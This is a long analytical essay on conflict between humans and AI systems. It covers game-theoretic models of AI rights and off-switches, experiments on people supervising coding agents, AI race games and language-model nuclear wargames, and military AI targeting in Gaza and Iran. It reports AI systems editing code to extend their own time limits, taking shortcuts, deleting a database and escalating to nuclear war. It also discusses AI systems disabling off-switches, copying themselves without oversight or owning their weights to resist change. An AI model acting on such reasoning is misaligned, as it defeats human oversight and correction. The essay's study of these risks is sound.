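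Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also help build better ones, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. Powell likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future strength.

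An AI system that agrees to let humans install an off-switch becomes weaker in any later dispute, and so do humans who agree to let a system improve itself. Goldstein compares disputes over such concessions to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage.

In a doctoral dissertation on shifts in power between states, Fuerst argues that people overrate this danger, because a rising state has strong reasons to reassure a declining one. The AI system in the example would have the same reasons, since an early war is bad for it. But a system that planned to break its promise later would also offer reassurance, so humans would need reassurance they could check, such as a limit on the system's computing power.

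### Limits on how far a conflict goes

Once a conflict starts, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein describes a stag hunt in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit its fighting only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

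People often solve such problems with focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that armies stop at rivers and coastlines, and that states avoid using nuclear weapons partly because each expects the others to do the same. Such limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

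Goldstein suggests creating similarities, for example by separating civilian AI systems from military ones or by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. These measures might help contain a conflict but would not necessarily prevent one. A territory could also give the systems a base from which to grow stronger, which would make the shift in power worse.

### Legal rights for AI systems

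Protecting AI systems from deletion could change the payoffs, but Salib and Goldstein find this approach fragile. Suppose a legal penalty leads humans to treat an obedient system better, so that it gets 1,500 instead of nothing and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans still prefer using the system to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 in the original game, no transfer would work, because the system would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would be left with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because every gain for the system is a loss for them.

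Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can, so that both sides can gain. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

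The game then becomes a stag hunt, so rights do not guarantee peace. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights before AI systems become dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

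The result also depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the discounting is light. If trade has a fixed chance of more than 0.06% of ending after each exchange, the expected gains from trade never reach 5,000. With one exchange a day, each side would need to believe that trade had at least about an 80% chance of lasting the year. These figures come from made-up payoffs, but they show that expected shifts in power matter, because a side that expects its partner to turn on it soon has less reason to keep trading.

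In the two-period example, rights could still give humans a reason not to strike. Suppose trade adds 0.3 to the second pot as long as there is no war. The AI system still needs 0.5, so humans can now get up to 0.8 in that period and 1.8 in total, which is more than the 1.7 they expect from striking. But the system might use its earnings to grow stronger. If the humans' later chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the system would need 0.8, and humans could get no more than 0.5. Their total would be back to at most 1.5, so they would strike early.

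Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but reply that in their model a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. The delay would be harmful if the system used it to become too strong for humans to resist, so they would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. They would also consider banning them from buying weapons. A system with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Their reply is reasonable if the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if humans and AI systems would have stayed at peace anyway, making the systems richer could add a risk for little benefit.

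Trade must also remain worthwhile after AI systems become better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage makes this possible. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 instead of losing $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take their energy than to trade with them.

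There is some evidence from human societies that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. However, none of the groups involved could copy itself or become many times more capable within a few years, as AI systems might.

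### Better measurement and limits on sudden gains

Goldstein also proposes better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how models work, and war games that involve AI systems. These measures could bring the two sides' estimates closer together and so prevent wars that start from misjudgement. They would not prevent the early strike in the two-period example, where both sides already know the odds. A test showing that a system was improving faster than expected could even lead humans to strike sooner.

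A cap on capabilities limits the shift in power directly. In the example, it would have to keep the humans' later chance of winning at 0.6 or above. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and preventing them from improving other AI systems. Humans could then also use measurement to check that the cap was holding. The cap would have to last, since humans who expected someone to lift it next year would have the same reason to strike now. Developers would also have to accept it, although each might fear losing ground to rivals.

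Humans could instead make a later conflict worse for the AI system. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. If a conflict in the second period reduced the system's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.1, the system could expect only 0.2 from fighting, and humans could again get up to 1.8 by waiting. But the system would have a reason to disable either one before humans could use it.

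### Whether an AI system can keep a bargain

These models treat all AI systems as a single player, but there may be many of them with different goals. Goldstein replies that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war, since guerrillas and rebels often fight with little central control. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies with the same goal could act as one. Goldstein's argument makes a war more plausible, but it does not make a deal easier, because an agreement with some loosely organised systems may not stop the others, and humans are divided too.

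Another objection is that AI systems may have no lasting goals. A system that cares only about finishing its current task has little reason to fight for its future. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to build systems with longer-term goals because such systems can do more valuable work. If they are wrong, there may be no race to act first, but the promise of years of profitable trade would not influence the system either.

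Copying and retraining also complicate contracts with AI systems. If one copy breaks a contract, a court has to decide whether the others must pay. If the owner retrains a system, the new version may have goals that conflict with what the old one agreed to. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computers they need. This would protect them from unwanted changes, but it would also take away people's main means of stopping them. The paper leaves open how to count agents that can be copied.

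Humans may find it just as hard to make a binding promise. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* points out that AI systems have no way to deal with people who break an agreement, and that humans could not enforce one after the systems surpassed them. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights early carries little risk, partly because people would probably override those rights if AI systems did something frightening. But that would also give a system that can plan ahead less reason to rely on its rights.

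## Experiments on people who supervise AI or fear falling behind

Experiments can test some of the assumptions about human behavior in models of delegation and conflict. At the two payment companies, human review was worth keeping only if reviewers caught the agents' mistakes. Many accounts of competition also assume that people accept more risk when a rival might overtake them.

### Programmers who missed hidden faults

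*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. It says participants felt confident while missing faults that set off no warning (silent defects), because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. The original study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found a wider range of causes.

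Each participant used an agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. On the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the code, participants could read, edit and test it, and could question the agent.

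For example, one function had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an organisation learns little about whether supervisors have fixed a defect by asking how confident they are.

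In 6 of the 43 misses, participants relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they added only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 5, they tested for a different problem. In 5 more, their own test exposed the fault but they did not understand the result, and in 4 they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. The explanation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore fits most of the misses, but in the last nine, participants had the evidence they needed and still handed in faulty code.

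Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference does not prove that participants who missed the defect would have found it by looking longer. Still, more than ten minutes on one short function is far longer than the nine seconds another coding agent took to delete a company's database.

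Skill in the underlying work seemed to help. People who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that alertness fades quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The drop fits what one person told the researchers in earlier interviews, that they stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

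Feedback, by contrast, may help supervisors catch more defects. Participants saw their results after the first round of three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain part of this, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Someone who supervises an agent at work may not learn about a missed defect for months, if at all.

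Reports from everyday use are less precise but suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said that their attention to an agent's permission requests was limited or had declined. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that users typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output. The agents rarely helped by signalling uncertainty, and those like Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

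### Recruiters and nurses

Paying less attention to a reliable system can be sensible, because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how this affects results among 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each one either no AI or an AI system that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and the recruiters knew which they had.

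Recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system. They spent longer on each application and learned where the system went wrong, while those with better systems worked faster and left more to the AI. The experiment assigned the systems at random, so it gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey could.

Dell'Acqua does not recommend buying worse software. A recruiter who always follows a 99% accurate system will almost always be right. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people stop checking it but still makes mistakes they could have caught. If those mistakes are disastrous, even a system that accurate may be dangerous.

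Lack of effort does not explain every failure. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI help, with an AI estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the estimate and the notes.

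Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% fall means that people rate emergencies as no more worrying than other cases, so at 120% participants rated emergencies as less worrying. This happened even with routine cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

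The researchers think participants were still trying but could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. If so, a reminder to pay attention might help the recruiters but would do little for the nurses. Asking nurses for their own ratings before they see the prediction might help more, but none of the four versions did this.

The value of such a tool depends partly on how often it misleads people. Suppose that accurate predictions improve judgement by 60% and misleading ones make it 108% worse. The tool then does more harm than good on average if more than about 36% of its predictions are misleading. A hospital might reject it at a much lower rate, because one missed emergency can outweigh many small improvements.

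### Whether skills fade with use

Automation bias can spoil a single decision, and regular use of AI might also erode the skills a supervisor needs. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reportedly found that when doctors worked without AI, they detected adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was in regular use and in 22.4% afterwards.

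This observational study compared two periods, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. To rule out such explanations, researchers would need to track similar doctors over the same months who had not used AI, and ideally choose at random which clinics got AI first. The figures also do not show how many adenomas the doctors found when the AI was on, or whether a few weeks without it would restore their old habits.

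Other evidence on AI agents is weaker because it consists of people's worries and impressions, and nobody measured their skills before and after. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 mostly very experienced programmers who use coding agents, and 12 of them named losing their understanding of their own code as a leading concern. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported getting rusty at coding.

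Lisanne Bainbridge described this idea in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it now applies to AI agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. If they are right, a company will gradually come to overestimate how quickly its staff can intervene unless it keeps measuring.

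### What a supervisor needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists four requirements for effective oversight. The supervisor must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. The first three make the fourth possible, since a pause button, for example, is of little use to a supervisor who cannot tell when to press it.

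Their evidence comes from fieldwork, including in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The laboratory's team examines the agents' results and logs afterwards rather than watching them continuously, so these cases show what a careful audit can uncover, not how fast a person can stop an agent.

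Passi and Singh also describe an incident from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system that runs scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit can serve as a circuit breaker only if the agent cannot change it.

Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and report no new experiment. They argue that a person approving an agent's steps needs expert judgement and a good memory of what it has already done, while the agent produces more than a person can read. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the automatic checks. Passi is an author of both works, so their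 agreement is not independent confirmation.

Their recommendations go beyond this evidence. Passi and Singh want developers to make it easier to trace a result to the steps behind it and to set limits before an agent starts. They want employers to give supervisors time, training and authority, and to keep records that investigators can examine after an incident. They warn that supervisors will otherwise take the blame for failures they had no means to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues add training to recognise fatigue, rotation of staff and regular practice of the underlying skills. Fieldwork and a literature review can make these measures plausible, but showing how much each one helps would take trials.

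Both works also recommend deliberate friction, meaning points at which a person has to stop and think. In a timing race, this helps only if the agent waits too, because otherwise the time its supervisor spends on, say, a checklist just adds to her intervention time.

### A race between two people

Supervision experiments leave out the pressure of a rival, which Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie gave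 each player 50.

Only players who won or tied could be penalized for taking risks. A player who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the maximum chance of losing all earnings from the race, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that chance. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, with 97 people at the 10% level, 105 at 60% and 136 at 90%.

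From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and they found no difference. They added the 10% level later, and people chose unsafe development significantly more often at that level. The level of risk had some effect, but much less than one might expect. People's general attitude to risk, measured by their choices between gambles, did not predict whether they chose unsafe development.

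The rules help to explain this. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same earns 9 points for the rounds and 50 for the tie, or 59 in total. A player who chooses unsafe development once wins outright and earns 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so that player can expect about 99 points. But the rival has the same reason to take a small risk, and once he does, a player who always plays safe loses the prize.

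In unplanned analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the state of the race predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor. In one of their simpler models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to take a risk next, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full model. For players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Even the effect of the rival's move shrank by more than half, and narrowly missed significance, in a model that allowed for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

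The researchers did not randomly assign players to fall behind or control what a rival did, so these patterns may not be causal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. An unsafe choice could harm only the player who made it, whereas a payment company that drops human review also harms its competitor.

### The same race with language models

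Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players. They give the percentage of unsafe choices at each level of risk for five of the models. The table below shows these percentages and the human ones, rounded to the nearest whole number. The human figures leave out the first round.

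| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The Gemini models responded to the level of risk much more than people did, while GPT-5-nano rarely took risks at any level. Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, making unsafe choices almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of its next choice.

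People and AI models can behave differently even when they make unsafe choices at similar rates. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 54% of the time and people 56%, but the model's choices were only weakly related to the rival's last move. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, whereas every game Claude Opus 5 played fitted one of just two.

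In tests of seven models, two of them from outside the main group, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies delegated such decisions to AI, a sentence in a prompt could therefore affect the choice more than the actual danger does. Companies that used the same model with similar prompts might also all take the same risk at once, which a varied group of human managers would be less likely to do.

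It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they used. The results are a poor guide to how cautious any of these models would be when running a real company.

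### From the laboratory to an emergency

Laboratory tasks can make supervisors look better than they are. In the coding experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six tasks, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. A supervisor whose agent has worked correctly for months has much less reason to look closely on the day it fails.

The experimental tasks can also make supervisors look worse than they would be at work. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the work felt unimportant and that he or she would check more carefully if the stakes were high. Experienced staff also know their equipment and can ask colleagues. But according to AI Frontiers, studies show that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

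The larger gap is that none of the experiments on supervision asked anyone to stop an action already under way. The programmers moved on when they were satisfied, and the nurses rated patients whose emergencies were long over. The experiments therefore show whether people notice and understand a problem, but not whether they would do so before the harm window closed. A deadline would probably make people less careful, since some of those Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they check less when they are in a hurry.

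A closer test would put experienced staff in a realistic simulator for long shifts, introduce rare faults without warning, and record how long each person took to notice the fault, understand it and correct it, including the time before the correction took effect. Researchers could use those times to estimate how often people lose a timing race. Military exercises already provide some of these conditions.

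## Military exercises, simulations and operations

Military staff often have to make decisions quickly, so their exercises can show how much time AI saves and how it affects the quality of their plans. Simulations can also include decisions to start a nuclear war. Real operations provide the most relevant evidence, but governments keep most records of them secret.

### Faster plans in Air Force exercises

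In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force ran DASH 2, a two-week experiment in Las Vegas. Seven teams of developers built software to help battle managers choose the best available weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

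Major General Robert Claude later gave reporters a more cautious account (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Breaking Defense, 2025). Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans were viable, and the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

Both accounts could be true, because people also make plans that would not work. In DASH 3, a later experiment in the series, staff took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable, though this compares the best software with typical staff. The organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand, so DASH 3 was a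 limited test of the kind of error Claude had described.

Producing options faster does not always lead to faster decisions. If checking a plan takes two minutes, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff in DASH 2 needed to write three. A commander can save time by checking only the plans that the software ranks highest, but then the software does most of the choosing.

A longer list of options doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. Suppose 70% of the software's plans are viable, and a reviewer approves all of those but catches only 40% of the faulty ones. That is about the rate at which the programmers supervising a coding agent fixed silent defects. Out of 100 plans, she would approve 70 good ones and 18 faulty ones, so about a fifth of those she approved would fail. If 97% of the plans were viable, less than 2% of those she approved would fail. Better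 software would therefore help her much more than a longer list of options.

A plan that is viable with the aircraft and fuel available may still destroy the wrong building or widen a war. DASH 2 gave participants their targets, so it could not show whether AI helps anyone decide whether to attack.

### A deadline in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

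The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a score but did not show the scores to the models. Scores started at 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and at 850 for threatening strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had chosen.

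Nine games had no stated deadline, although they ended after 40 turns at most. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its most extreme action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

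In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule then turned this into all-out nuclear war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

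GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its opponents. In the regime game, Gemini identified GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it carried out. On the turn when GPT-5.2 began its nuclear campaign, Gemini predicted a conventional attack. People who test a model only in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

The deadline was the turn on which the game would end. It did not limit how long the model could think, so the result bears on how a model acts when defeat is about to become final, not on whether haste makes it careless. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games with deadlines included crises over regime survival and fear of a first strike, while the games without them concerned alliances and shifts in power. A better test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

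The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, and why at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These figures are a poor guide to how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative, because the scoring rules were the same with and without a deadline.

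*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether other languages could strengthen a model's restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe another wargame with AI players and argue that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

### Experienced players and a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two wargames in 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. In the games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. The rival's moves were the same for everyone and became more aggressive over three rounds, ending with widespread conventional strikes.

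The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One knew how much AI the rival used in its military and government, while the other knew only that the rival used some. This difference had no significant effect on the players' overall strategy, the force of their first responses or their estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Both groups tried to calm the crisis, mostly by combining diplomacy with other kinds of pressure.

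The players' choices differed significantly in the final round. Those who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not chose a stronger conventional response, hoping that a show of force would make up for what they did not know and persuade the rival to back down. Uncertainty about the other side's AI may therefore be dangerous even if the AI works well.

CSIS concludes that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently likely to cause escalation, but the games were too limited to support this conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could not show how people would have behaved without it. With 29 players, the games could also have missed a moderate effect. CSIS did not vary how fast the AI worked or how long the players had to respond.

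The two studies do not show that people are more cautious than AI, even though the human players looked for a way out and the language models made no concessions. The human players had instructions to limit the risk of a wider war, and no formula turned their choices into gains or losses of territory. A fair comparison would put people and models in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024 with a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive than the human experts.

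### Review time in Gaza

The best-known figures for how long people spend approving AI-assisted attacks come from press interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, quote one officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said 36,000 more targets were always waiting.

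*Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing the original press investigation and Human Rights Watch, adds that officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. According to the original investigation, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, officers checked that the target was a man.

In 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of one stage of the work, so it may not be typical. Both sides agree that a person was involved in the decision but disagree about how much that person examined.

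If the officers' account is right, Lavender had a human in the loop, and the pressure to hurry came from the queue of targets. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 36,000 targets would finish in 200 hours, but at ten minutes each the list would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A commander who wanted proper reviews would need many more officers or a much shorter list.

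Hill and Gerras expect such queues to make human approval unworkable in high-intensity war. They argue that overloaded staff will approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. They conclude that systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument is strongest when an enemy sets the pace, as with incoming missiles. It is weaker when an army draws up its own list of targets, because the army can usually choose to attack fewer of them.

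### Target volume in Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the opening day, according to Vision of Humanity. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a statement cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a video statement reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

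Much of this speed came from the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. The user can then order the strike on the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, striking over 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using the system matched a team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

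A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target can't be inferred from that rate, because many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months. Cooper's assurance that a person decides could be true of a review of any length. To find out how carefully people reviewed the targets, investigators would need records of when each one reached a reviewer, when the reviewer approved it and how many the reviewers rejected.

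A US cruise missile apparently hit a girls' elementary school on the first day of the Iran war. Military investigators blamed human error and outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, though many people online had suspected AI, according to a New York Times report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part. The strike is therefore not good evidence of an AI failure, but it shows the limits of a quick check, since a reviewer who compares a target with an outdated record will find that they match.

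Press investigators have also questioned whether faster targeting is more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined the early use of Maven's AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. AI may not have caused the rise in deaths, because other factors, such as the number of strikes, could also have changed. But those who say that AI makes attacks more precise still need to produce evidence.

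Even accurate strikes may not achieve a war's aims. Almost nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The targeting systems did not assess whether more strikes would bring success.

### The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's decision

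Two older cases show how people respond when an automated system reports an attack and they have very little time to judge whether the report is right.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The equipment that identified the aircraft as friendly had apparently failed. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Its designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

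In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar detected no missiles, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

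The Patriot crews had a much shorter harm window than Petrov. A missile aimed at a battery may arrive within a minute or so, while one fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. Petrov also had a reason to doubt the warning, and that reason did not depend on the satellites. Without such independent evidence, the extra minutes might not have helped him.

Neither case proves a general rule. If the missiles had been real, Petrov's decision could have left Soviet leaders less time to respond, and a Patriot crew that doubts every warning may die when one is correct. But ignoring a real warning and believing a false one are not equally harmful. A false belief that a nuclear attack has begun could start a war that nobody intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore asks whether AI systems that control dangerous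 weapons could leave room for people to disobey, as some did in the past.

### How two automated forces could escalate

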